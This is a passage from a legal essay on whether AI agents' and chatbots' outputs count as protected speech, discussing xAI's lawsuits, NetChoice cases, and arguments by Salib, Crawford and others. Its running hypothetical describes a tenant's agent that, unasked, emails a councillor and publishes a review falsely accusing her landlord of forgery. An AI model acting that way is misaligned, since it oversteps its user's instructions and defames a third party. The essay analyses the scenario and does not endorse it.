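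When the user sets only a goal, whether the agent's message is her speech depends partly on what that goal is. Suppose the tenant tells her agent to persuade the councillor to have the building inspected, and doesn't read the email it sends. She has decided to speak, chosen the audience and supplied the main point, which is roughly what Grant's campaign did when it sent circulators into the street. Under *Meyer*, she has a good argument that the email is her speech. But the tenant actually asked only for working heating, and never decided to contact a politician, let alone what to say to one. Agency law has rules for attributing such unrequested steps to the person behind them, but a person can be answerable for a message she did not express.

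A standing instruction can involve more direction than that. A tenants' union might tell its agent to email the local councillor whenever a member reports broken heating, which could produce thousands of emails over a winter. The union clearly wants to send a political message. The number of emails shouldn't weaken its claim to be the speaker, though it may give a legislature other reasons to limit mass messaging. Colorado's ban was unconstitutional partly because it shrank the campaigners' audience. If the union writes one letter and the agent fills in the names, every copy is the union's speech, just as every copy of a printed leaflet would be.

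The union's claim weakens if the agent composes each email afresh and chooses its recipients, and nobody at the union looks at any of the emails. According to *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue that distance between a bot's creator and its words shouldn't reduce First Amendment protection. But their argument is about people who program bots, who have usually made more choices about a bot's words than someone who subscribes to an agent and gives it one instruction.

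### Borrowing the authorship test from copyright

Kate Crawford, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, thinks copyright law already has a way to draw this line. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with the US Copyright Office and listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The office refused, and a federal appeals court later agreed that only a human can be an author under the Copyright Act. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Crawford imagines Thaler telling the same machine to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI", and the machine choosing the targets, writing the attacks and posting them. She asks why, if a state banned this, the Constitution should treat the attacks as anyone's speech.

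Crawford proposes that courts ask two questions before they treat output as a person's speech. The first is how much a human contributed to the expression. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera made the image, because he posed Wilde and chose the costume. The second is how predictable the output was. The Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. She can predict the subject and general style, but the software determines the rhymes and words, so she isn't the author.

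Under this test, a journalist who drafts an article and uses AI to tighten it is speaking. An artist who generates hundreds of images and arranges some of them into a composition is speaking only through the selection and arrangement. A campaign worker whose agents write, post and refine thousands of messages from a general objective isn't speaking. To avoid deterring people who can't afford a lawsuit, Crawford would presume in favour of anyone who can show a meaningful contribution, for example with chat logs or earlier drafts. Crawford would presume against output that appears faster than any human could oversee, or that comes entirely from a high-level command. The tenant's email to the councillor would probably fail, since it came from a single high-level request for working heating.

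The test is practical because it uses evidence people already have, but it is too strict for free speech, where a mistake does much more harm than in copyright. When the Copyright Office refuses to register a poem, people can still read it and can copy it more freely than before, but if a court decides that a poem isn't speech, the state can ban it. Crawford's presumptions reduce this problem without removing it.

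Copyright also protects how someone expresses an idea, not the idea, whereas political speech matters largely because of its ideas. Suppose the tenant tells her agent to write to the councillor that the city should fine landlords who leave people without heat. She probably has no copyright in the email because the agent picks every word, but the opinion is hers, and she decided who should hear it. The same is true when she approves a draft. Someone who reads another person's poem aloud at a protest is clearly speaking, even though they didn't write it.

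Mark and Scher also reject predictability as a test. They concede that a language model gives its user less control than a paintbrush gives a painter, and that advanced agents may produce text, or even actions, far beyond what the user intended. They still think a tool's unpredictability "does not negate the user's speech", because she means to convey a message through it even if the tool distorts that message. This seems right when the user does intend a message. For example, a protester who holds up a slogan she pulled out of a hat without looking is still protesting.

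Their reply doesn't cover a user who had no message in mind. Mark and Scher themselves point out that burning a flag in protest is protected expression, while accidentally dropping one into a fire is not. If the tenant had asked her agent to review the landlord and it had exaggerated, the review would be a distorted version of something she wanted to say. But she asked only for working heating, so she is closer to the person who dropped the flag. She may well prefer that the review not count as her speech, since it falsely accuses the landlord of forgery.

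## The view that the developer speaks, or is protected as an intermediary

A tenant's AI agent might accuse her landlord of forgery even though neither she nor anyone at the company that built the agent meant to make that accusation. But people at the company decided how the agent should write and what it should refuse to write, and the company has rights of its own. It can argue that training and instructing a model is its own expression, so a state that interferes with the model interferes with a speaker. Separately, it can argue that it carries its users' speech, and that the First Amendment protects carriers, as it protects booksellers and social media platforms.

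A developer can argue in the same lawsuit that it is speaking through its agent and that it is protected as an intermediary, though the two arguments fit together awkwardly. If it is the author of a tenant's review of her landlord, it has a good objection when a state tries to control what such reviews say, but it is in a bad position when the landlord sues. It has a better answer to the landlord if it only carries the tenant's words, but then its objection to the state is weaker. One company can do both, as newspapers do when they write editorials and print readers' letters, so a court would have to look at which part of the agent's behaviour a law affects.

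### Training a model as a way of speaking

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* argues that the company speaks through its model, Grok, and describes making a model as a series of editorial judgments. Engineers choose the texts the model learns from. They then fine-tune it, which can mean training it further on sample questions with answers they consider good. They must decide, for example, whether a good legal answer cites every relevant case or only the main ones. People or other models rank the model's answers by criteria the developer sets. The developer can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every query, and add filters that block some answers before the user sees them.

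In one of xAI's examples, a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could fine-tune a model on slanted data until it named Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Denver's Nikola Jokić, as the best player. If the developer did this on purpose, the answer would express the developer's opinion about as clearly as a newspaper column would. A state that ordered the answer switched back would be telling the developer what to say.

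Most of what a model writes doesn't express its developer's views, because nobody at the company has an opinion on the matter or knows that the question came up. In another of xAI's examples, a blogger asked several models whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fill up a car. Grok answered "drive" and the others answered "walk", which xAI takes as a sign of "some form of eco-bias" in its rivals' programming. It seems more likely that the other models missed that the car has to be at the pump, and a mistake that no developer wanted is poor evidence of a developer's viewpoint.

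A developer's choices in training a model may be its speech even if the model's outputs are not. A school expresses something when it decides what to teach, and a state that rewrote its syllabus would burden that expression, but a former pupil's essay isn't the school's speech. Similarly, xAI could have a good claim against a law that dictated how Grok should treat political topics, even if no particular answer counts as the company's speech. xAI goes much further and argues that every choice it makes in developing Grok is expressive. That can't be right, since some of those choices only make the model faster or cheaper to run. Whether the code itself counts as speech is a separate question.

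Colorado's law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Their developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in a system's effects on different groups. They also had to tell business customers, the public and the attorney general about the risks. xAI argued that it would have to retrain or constrain Grok to promote the state's idea of fairness, that users would lose Grok's unaltered answers, and that the disclosures were compelled speech. It also pointed out that the law exempted systems that widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity, and argued that Colorado was therefore favouring one side of a political argument.

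The exemption is xAI's better point, because a state that permits some unequal effects and forbids others has to explain the difference. The rest of the argument is less convincing, since the law was mainly about decisions that affect people's lives. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring doesn't become a regulation of speech just because it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". A model that scores loan applications is closer to that employer than to a columnist. A general-purpose model like Grok is harder to classify, because the same training affects both its loan scores and its political essays.

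The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but on a different ground. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said the law "compels discrimination" because developers who are liable whenever a model affects groups unequally will adjust its output by race or sex to avoid liability. A court could have accepted this argument and struck the law down without deciding whether training a model is expression.

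The court had not ruled on the speech claims when the law changed. Both sides had asked it to suspend enforcement, and it agreed, HR Dive reported. On 14 May 2026, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which companies must follow from January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that in early October the lawsuit was continuing, enforcement was still on hold, and the attorney general had scheduled a 26 October hearing on detailed rules. xAI has also sued California over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A district court denied xAI's request to block that law temporarily, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block.

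### Booksellers, parades and shopping centres

The claim that developers are protected as carriers has a longer history. In *Smith v. California*, the Supreme Court accepted that a state may punish a grocer for selling bad food even if he thought it was good. It treated a bookseller differently because booksellers who had to vouch for every book would keep lawful ones off their shelves. The Court didn't decide what a bookseller must know, but it said a prosecutor could prove knowledge from the circumstances, without a witness who had seen the bookseller read the book.

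An AI company is in one way worse off than Smith, since it can't inspect text that doesn't exist yet. But Smith hadn't written the book, and the company built the system that writes the text. *Smith* therefore helps a developer most when the unlawful content comes from the user, as it would if the tenant dictated a libel and her agent posted it. When the agent invents the libel itself, the developer starts to look more like the maker of the bad food, although food doesn't contain ideas. (A federal statute known as Section 230 gives websites a separate shield for what other people post.)

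*Smith* limits the punishment of people who distribute speech, while other cases concern when a state may force them to distribute it. A Florida law required any newspaper that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply free of charge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck the law down because choosing what to print is the editors' job, and the law made them publish what they thought they shouldn't.

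*Hurley* (1995) applied this to people who write nothing themselves. A veterans' group organised Boston's St Patrick's Day parade and let in almost anyone who applied, but it refused a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish Americans who wanted to march behind their own banner. Massachusetts courts ordered the organisers to admit them. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the organisers were speaking through their choice of marchers even though they had no single message. Spectators see a parade as a whole, and each group adds something to it. The Court contrasted this with cable television, where viewers pick among unrelated programmes.

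Hosting other people's speech doesn't always count as speaking, however. In *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), high school students were collecting signatures for a political petition at a California shopping centre when a guard told them to leave. California's constitution gave them a right to stay, and the Supreme Court held that this did not violate the owner's freedom of speech. The centre was open to the public, so people were unlikely to take the students' views for the owner's, and he could put up a sign disowning them. In *FAIR*, law schools wanted to keep out military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people, and Congress threatened to withdraw funding from their universities. The Court again saw no violation, because a school doesn't speak by letting recruiters hold interviews. It distinguished *Hurley* and *Tornillo*, where the law had altered the complaining speaker's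 own message.

Congress required cable operators to reserve up to a third of their channels for local broadcasters. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that operators speak when they select channels, but it applied only intermediate scrutiny because the rule didn't depend on what the broadcasters said. Three years later it upheld the rule by five votes to four. A developer could likewise show that it is speaking and still lose to a rule that doesn't depend on what is said.

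The Supreme Court considered these cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted the largest social media platforms' power to remove or demote posts, partly because legislators thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both lawsuits back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered, such as private messages. But it explained that when Facebook and YouTube apply their written standards to their main feeds, they are editing, much as a newspaper does. The Court said this was true even though they publish nearly everything people send them and few users would mistake a stranger's post for the platform's opinion.

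The majority said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any standards of the platform's own. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, discussed such feeds in the separate opinion that Judge Conway later relied on in *Garcia*. She wrote that if a platform's owners dislike a kind of post and write an algorithm to remove it, the algorithm carries out their choice. She had doubts about whether the same is true when the owners leave an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful, or when an algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts he will like.

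### Two judges disagree about feeds that follow the user

California forbids platforms from showing a user they know is a minor a feed based on information about that user, unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that these feeds are the platforms' own speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit declined to decide this for all platforms at once. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Ninth Circuit described a spectrum from feeds that express "a platform's unique message to the world" to feeds that reflect users' own preferences. Each company would have to bring its own evidence because their algorithms differ.

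Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenged the rules, and on 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block them while the cases continue. Meta's system, for instance, estimates how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines the estimates into a score that ranks the posts. The companies said that the resulting feed conveys a message, roughly that they think the user will find these posts interesting. Davila thought this message had no content of its own, because the algorithm supplies the content from the user's past behaviour, making the feed "merely a mirror". For example, a user may see many cat videos because of their own past behaviour, not because Meta's executives have a high opinion of cats.

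Davila treated content moderation differently. When YouTube removes posts that promote voter suppression, the removal expresses the judgment of people at YouTube that such posts are bad. California's rules don't restrict such removals. The companies also pointed out that their employees had made choices, such as setting the algorithms to maximise engagement. Davila replied that such a goal isn't a message, however many people worked on it. He gave little weight to the users' right to receive information, because minors could still search for what they wanted.

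Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, strongly disagrees. In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), he complains that the ruling relies on a question that *Moody* left unanswered and that Barrett raised without exploring. Davila does overstate *Moody* when he writes that the Court was sceptical of personalised feeds, since the majority only set them aside. But he acknowledges that *Moody* didn't decide the issue, and he gives reasons of his own. The trouble with those reasons is that publishers have always tried to give people what they want, and a magazine that commissions whatever its readers ask for in surveys is still speaking. Davila's best answer would be that the magazine's editors at least know what they are printing.

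A federal judge in Arkansas, Timothy Brooks, had taken a broader view of what platforms express. Arkansas's Act 901 made platforms liable for any design or algorithm that they should have known would cause a user to buy drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. Brooks temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas, December 2025). He used YouTube as an example. Its homepage recommends videos based partly on past searches, so someone who has looked for cats will see more cats. Under the act, YouTube would have to treat a search for how to tie a noose differently or risk liability, which would replace its editorial judgment with the state's.

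Differences between the two laws explain some of the disagreement. A platform in Arkansas had to look at what posts said to comply, whereas California's rules apply whatever the posts are about. Still, Brooks treated YouTube's homepage as the product of editorial judgment even when the recommendations followed from the user's own searches, and Davila would not have. They agree that some platform features aren't expression. Brooks thought Arkansas could probably regulate infinite scrolling and autoplay, since a platform expresses hardly anything by choosing them.

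### When the agent does what its user wants

The dispute over feeds matters for agents because their developers sell them as doing what the user wants. If a court followed Davila, the tenant would be the one who supplies the content when she asks for the heating to work. The company has no view on her heating and will never learn that her agent wrote to a councillor. It presumably trained the agent to be helpful, but helpfulness is a goal, like maximising engagement, and has no particular content until someone asks for something. If a company advertised its agent as an extension of the user, the state would probably quote the advertisement in court.

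An agent still differs from a feed, because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while an agent composes sentences, all of them influenced by the developer's training. The email to the councillor might be polite and brief because people at the company prefer such emails. If a state required agents to write more deferentially to politicians, the company could fairly say that the state was changing its work. But that claim would cover the email's style better than the complaint about the landlord, and the complaint most needs protection.

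The developer's claim is stronger when the agent refuses the user. In its Colorado complaint, xAI quotes an instruction that lets one version of Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and look for a non-partisan one. With that instruction, xAI put its own view of how to discuss politics ahead of the user's, which is much closer to the written standards in *Moody* than to Davila's mirror. The same is true of an agent that won't draft racist letters because its developer finds them repugnant.

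If a state required every agent to draft letters for any lawful political cause, the developer would cite *Tornillo* and *Hurley*. The state would cite *PruneYard* and *FAIR*, since the letter goes out under the user's name and nobody would take it for the company's opinion. The developer would probably have the stronger argument, because *Moody* didn't require any risk of confusion and because an agent has to compose the letter, whereas the shopping centre in *PruneYard* only had to allow a table on its property. A state might have a better chance with a rule requiring agents to deliver letters their users have already written, since the company would only have to host the speech.

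The developer's right therefore protects the user unreliably. It belongs to the company, which can use it to resist a law that would have helped her, and it is weakest when the agent faithfully does what she asks. Her agent could write to the councillor only as long as the company allowed it. The carrier's claim serves her better, because a company defending its freedom to carry her email also defends her freedom to send it.

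### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law

A second lawsuit by xAI involves a tool that does what its users ask. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law against AI "nudification". It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part absent from the original photo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Companies could be fined up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. xAI, whose Grok Imagine edits and generates images, sued on 27 July, a few days before the law took effect.

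xAI can hardly claim that such images are its own message, because it told the court that it forbids users to make nude deepfakes of people without their consent (MPR News, 2026) and argued that the law would abridge its *users'* First Amendment rights. It also objects that the law is content-based and far too broad. News From The States describes one of its examples, an AI-generated picture that President Trump posted of himself and several cabinet members in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial's reflecting pool. xAI argues that the men's bare chests could make the picture illegal. The Next Web (2026) calls that reading contestable and notes that the law exempts tools that require real technical skill.

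xAI's argument about penalties resembles the bookseller's in *Smith*. It calculated that a service whose users made 100,000 banned images could owe $50 billion, and said it would have to cut back lawful editing features to be safe. If a company would owe the money however careful it had been and whatever it knew, courts should take this seriously. But xAI has options that Smith lacked, such as testing its filters and tightening them when they fail. Minnesota also has a strong reason to act. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

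A federal district court turned xAI down twice, on 31 July and 4 September. It did so mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and it did not discuss whether the speech claims were likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended enforcement of the law during the appeal. Bot Mutiny notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Appeals courts usually consider a party's chances of winning before granting such an order, so the judges may have seen some merit in xAI's case. But the law's breadth could have persuaded them without their accepting any claim about AI developers' rights.

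## The view that there is no protection unless a person means what is said

The tenant never read the email that her AI agent sent to the councillor, and nobody at the company that built the agent knew about the email. If the software didn't mean anything by it either, perhaps nobody was speaking to the councillor, and the First Amendment has nothing to protect. People hold this view, or something close to it, for different reasons. Some think AI output isn't speech at all. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks it may be the speech of something without rights, and that courts should protect it much less than a person's words.

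### Salib on developers, users and listeners

Salib also advises the Center for AI Safety. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* starts from a practical worry. A law that stops AI systems from giving people recipes for chemical weapons has to restrict output. If output had full protection, a state might have to prove that someone intended a dangerous answer to cause imminent crime before it could penalise the answer. But an inconvenient result doesn't make output any less like speech, so the argument depends on who is communicating.

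In Salib's account, developers speak through software when they choose a message and work to make the software convey it. In the video game *Papers, Please*, the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. Its creator could leave some scenes to chance, but had to make sure that none of them made tyranny look humane. Companies that build language models instead want them to be able to write about anything, because that is what makes them valuable. GPT-4 could describe how a beetle called the western corn rootworm mates, and it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI meant to convey a message about that.

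Developers do train models to be polite or kind, but Salib doesn't think this makes the output their speech. A mother who has taught her child kindness isn't speaking when the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", and may not like Jennifer. An article in Lawfare replies that newspaper owners also set a direction and leave the writing to others, so choosing training data shouldn't count for less than hiring reporters. But reporters know what they are writing, so a newspaper story has a speaker even if the owner never reads it. The company can't rely on speech rights of its own either. Salib reads *Citizens United* to mean that corporations have speech rights only so that people don't lose theirs by organising, so a company isn't speaking if nobody in it is.

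Salib argues that a model's output is not its user's speech. In one example, Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine Alfredo, and Betty writes one that mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't include. The mistake is Betty's because she wrote the haiku. Salib thinks people who ask ChatGPT for a poem are in Amber's position, since they want something they haven't already thought of. If Amber likes the haiku and chants it in the street, she is speaking, and so is a user who reads a model's slogan and posts it. But a law against generating certain output applies before there is any output for the user to adopt.

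The comparison with Betty works less well for agents, because Betty wrote the haiku for Amber to read. If Amber had asked Betty to persuade the mayor to mend a road, the plea would be partly Amber's even though Betty chose the words, much as the petition circulators in *Meyer v. Grant* carried the campaigners' message. Salib's point about adoption, though, counts more strongly against protection for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's user can read an answer before passing it on, but if an agent sends an email as soon as it has written it, the user has no chance to adopt the words as her own.

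Salib accepts that Americans have a right to hear from speakers who have no rights themselves, but thinks this right is weak. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, where American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist, the government needed only a legitimate reason to keep him out. Sunstein thinks the result depended on the government's special power over immigration. Salib disagrees, citing *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Supreme Court stopped the deportation of a foreign union leader accused of communist ties. Unlike the Belgian, the union leader lived in the United States and therefore had speech rights. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. The prisoners had no right to give such interviews, so only the journalists' interest in listening remained,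 and the state's concern about discipline outweighed it.

These cases give Salib less support than they seem to. The union leader was already in the country, where the government has less power over foreigners than it has at the border, so *Bridges* doesn't show which difference mattered. In *Pell*, the Court also relied on the fact that prisoners could still write letters and that journalists had as much access to prisons as anyone else. *Lamont* is a bigger problem for Salib's argument, because the readers won even though the sources were foreign governments. Salib treats it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court based its decision on the readers' own rights.

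On a panel organised by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) in September, Barthold offered a more intuitive counterexample. Americans have a right to read Aristotle, just as they have a right to read Machiavelli. If the reader's right were weak whenever the source had no rights, a state could apparently ban Aristotle for any legitimate reason. Salib could answer that a publisher who decides to print Aristotle adopts his words and is fully protected, whereas nobody at an AI company has adopted the tenant's summary of the inspection records, because nobody there has read it. This answer is reasonable, but it makes a reader's right to Aristotle depend on a publisher, and it's hard to believe that a state could confiscate an old copy from someone's shelf just because no publisher was involved.

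Salib's position is milder than the article's title suggests. Salib also treats AI systems as tools for speaking, like loudspeakers or television cables, so a law that burdened people's use of them, such as a ban on agents that write to officials, would have to survive intermediate scrutiny.

### Speech certainty

Austin and Levy (2025) go further in *Speech Certainty*, arguing that words are speech only if the speaker knows for certain, at the moment of speaking, what those words are. The speaker may still choose them badly, and the audience may misunderstand them. Until recently all speech met this condition, so no court had to make it a requirement.

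Austin and Levy illustrate the principle with imaginary social networks. MeatUp's programmer hates vegetables and writes code that rejects any post containing the word "eggplant". PlumsUp is for pictures of plums. Its programmer has found that a picture that is at least 70% purple has a 78% chance of showing a plum, so her code publishes those pictures and rejects the rest. PlumGPT has the same aim, but its programmer trains a model on examples, and the model recognises plums 88% of the time. According to Austin and Levy, the First Amendment covers the first two feeds because the code does exactly what the programmer wrote. They say it doesn't cover PlumGPT's feed because the programmer didn't write the model's rules and can't fully explain them. Those rules came from gradient descent, a training process that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors.

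Oddly, the principle protects PlumsUp, the less accurate plum network. Its programmer doesn't know which pictures will appear, and more of them will be lilacs or eggplants than with PlumGPT. She does know the rule, so the principle depends on who wrote the rule rather than who knows what was said. A language model fails the test even more clearly than PlumGPT, because its developer can't list in advance what it might write.

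If protection requires speech certainty, meaning that a speaker knows what he is saying, then appealing to listeners' rights doesn't remove that requirement. Austin and Levy imagine an environmental group suing to stop a highway, claiming that its members have a right to hear the wind in the trees. The group would lose, and Austin and Levy think AI output is a closer question but otherwise no different. Their view still allows for a right to read Aristotle, because he knew what he was writing, even if his words reached the reader later. Barthold's example of Aristotle therefore shows that people can have a right to read an author who is dead and has no rights, but it doesn't show that they would have that right if there had never been a speaker.

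Counterexamples from before AI are hard to find. A senator may sign a letter without reading it, but an aide wrote the letter and knew what it said. The principle therefore seems to describe past cases well, though this doesn't show that courts protected the speech in those cases *because* someone was certain of it. Machine translation is a more serious problem. Suppose a tenant who speaks only Spanish writes to the councillor and has a model translate the letter into English. She knows what she meant, but neither she nor anyone else knows which English words the councillor will read. Read strictly, the principle would protect the Spanish letter but not the English one, which is hard to accept.

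The principle would also reach well beyond chatbots. Navaroli notes that it would cover spam filters, and Austin and Levy apply it mainly to social media feeds. *Moody* treated Facebook's and YouTube's enforcement of their own standards as editing, although they enforce many of those standards with machine learning. Austin and Levy reply that the Court had an undeveloped record and may decide differently once it sees how the algorithms work. That could happen, but for now they are asking courts to narrow a recent Supreme Court opinion.

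Under this principle, whether an agent's message is protected would depend on whether a person approved it, since nobody knows exactly what a message says if the agent writes and sends it by itself.

### Words without intent

Other writers focus more on whether anyone meant what was said than on what anyone knew. In 2021, the AI researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language according to probability, without reference to meaning. They wrote that readers mistake the result for meaningful text, but that it is "not grounded in communicative intent". They were writing about the risks of large models rather than constitutional law, but lawyers have since made similar arguments. Navaroli quotes Meetali Jain, whose organisation brought the Character.AI case, as saying that there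 is "a distinction to make between words and speech", and that only speech deserves First Amendment protection.

The law professors Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, who published *AI Outputs and the Limited Reach of the First Amendment* in the Washburn Law Journal (2024), turn the argument about probability into a legal one. In an earlier white paper, they wrote that output which merely resembles training data contains no ideas, thoughts, views or other creative elements. They consider the First Amendment irrelevant to such output.

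*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* rebuts this argument well, although Salib also opposes full protection. Protesters who chant a familiar slogan are certainly speaking, even though they aren't being creative. Models also do more than recombine their training data, since they form generalisations and use them to solve new problems. The claim that models only do statistics is the weakest part of the case for this view, and it has become less plausible over time.

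The argument from intent doesn't depend on how well a model reasons, since a model might reason very well and still not be trying to tell anyone anything. But even if a model did have intentions, they wouldn't give it rights. A federal appeals court remarked that a talking cat has no rights under the Bill of Rights because it isn't a person. Opponents of protection therefore need to show that no *person's* intention is enough, which is easier for the invented accusation in the tenant's review than for an email she asked her agent to write to the councillor.

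In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false information in an AI Overview, the summary it shows with search results. According to Navaroli, the court wrote that the text was the result of an algorithm and didn't express anyone's conviction. A court can evidently hold a company responsible for words even if it decides that nobody believed them.

### What *Brown* decided

The usual reply comes from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia wrote that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears. The Court rejected California's argument that games were different because the player takes part, pointing out that children had been choosing their own endings in adventure books since at least 1969. In *Speech Technologies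 Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) calls the opinion a bulwark against lawmakers who want weaker safeguards for new technology.

In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) uses *Brown* to argue that looking for a human speaker is a "side quest". Courts protect corporate, anonymous and fictional speech without linking it to an identifiable person, and ask only whether it communicates something. Lyons adds that if burning a flag can count as speech, it would be strange to exclude actual words.

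*Brown* doesn't settle this, because it explains how to treat speech in a new medium, and the dispute is over whether there is any speech. People wrote the games, and people also write anonymous pamphlets, novels and corporate statements, so those examples of Lyons's show only that a court needn't know who the author is. The flag example is worse for Lyons, because under the *Spence* test burning a flag counts as speech only if the person intends to convey a message. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown*, also warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one.

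*Brown* makes it harder for legislatures to deny AI output protection just because it is dangerous. The Court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for violent games, even though California thought them harmful. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, thinks current doctrine protects AI-generated content, and regrets it. Mei fears that if courts keep using the First Amendment to strike down laws that protect children and elections, it will become "a generalized veto on governance itself". Mei is therefore arguing for changing the doctrine, and concedes quite a lot to Lyons about what it is now.

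### A ban on criticising the governor

If a state banned AI systems from criticizing its governor but let them praise her, almost anyone would call it censorship. But if AI output isn't speech, it is hard to explain why the First Amendment forbids such a law. Even people who are wary of the AI companies take this danger seriously. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that officials who want to control which viewpoints people see are probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area.

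Opponents of protection might solve the problem by forbidding viewpoint discrimination (favouring one side of an argument) without treating every output as speech. They could borrow the rule from *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). The city had prosecuted a teenager for burning a cross on a Black family's lawn, under an ordinance against symbols that provoke anger on the basis of race, religion or sex. The Supreme Court assumed that the ordinance covered only fighting words, insults likely to provoke violence, which a state may ban. It still struck the ordinance down because it banned only fighting words on particular subjects. The Court gave an example very close to the governor's law, saying that a government may ban libel but may not ban only libel that criticises the government.

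So the First Amendment can limit a state's reasons for banning something even if it has little or no protection of its own. Applied to AI, this principle would invalidate the governor's law but still let the state ban instructions for making nerve gas, whatever the politics of the person asking.

*R.A.V.* was about expression, so its rule may not apply if AI output is like the sound of wind in the trees. Austin and Levy say in a footnote that the government may regulate what isn't speech. A court could get around this by looking at the state's purpose, since the only reason to ban criticism of a governor is to stop people from reading it. Salib thinks viewpoint-based bans are especially pernicious but isn't sure they would fail, because the law in *Mandel* singled out communists and the Court upheld the decision made under it. Salib therefore advises legislators to write evenhanded rules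 to be safe.

The second difficulty is that evenhanded rules can also censor. A state could forbid AI systems to discuss any serving official, favourably or not, or to mention the state election in the month before the vote. Both rules are neutral between viewpoints, but they would mostly help incumbents, who have other ways to be heard. To stop such laws, courts would have to examine restrictions on subjects as well as viewpoints. They would then be treating AI output much like speech when a state restricted it for its ideas, and like an ordinary product otherwise. That result seems sensible, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that the First Amendment is irrelevant.

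### Proving that a person is behind the words

Another objection is that this view is hard to apply in practice. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, imagines a campaign volunteer who tells an agent to promote a candidate and leaves it running for weeks. The state requires a label on machine-generated election posts but not on identical posts that a person wrote or adopted. Someone then has to decide which kind each post is, and they can't tell from the words alone. OpenAI withdrew its own tool for detecting AI text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that such detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than native speakers. A digital credential can prove that a real person holds an account, but not that she wrote or read a given post.

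Branum fears that governments, unable to tell whether a person means what a post says, will instead require people to prove that they are human before they post. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for sexual websites under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping out minors, who have no right to the material. A state could similarly argue that identity checks for everyone on social media are incidental to keeping out machines. Much of the burden would fall on anonymous speakers.

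The fear is reasonable for rules about posts and emails, where readers can't see who or what wrote them. The councillor, for instance, got a message from the tenant's own account. The fear is a much weaker objection to rules for the companies that run agents. As Branum acknowledges, a state that regulates a known chatbot provider doesn't have to work out whether a stranger online is human.

### Positions in between

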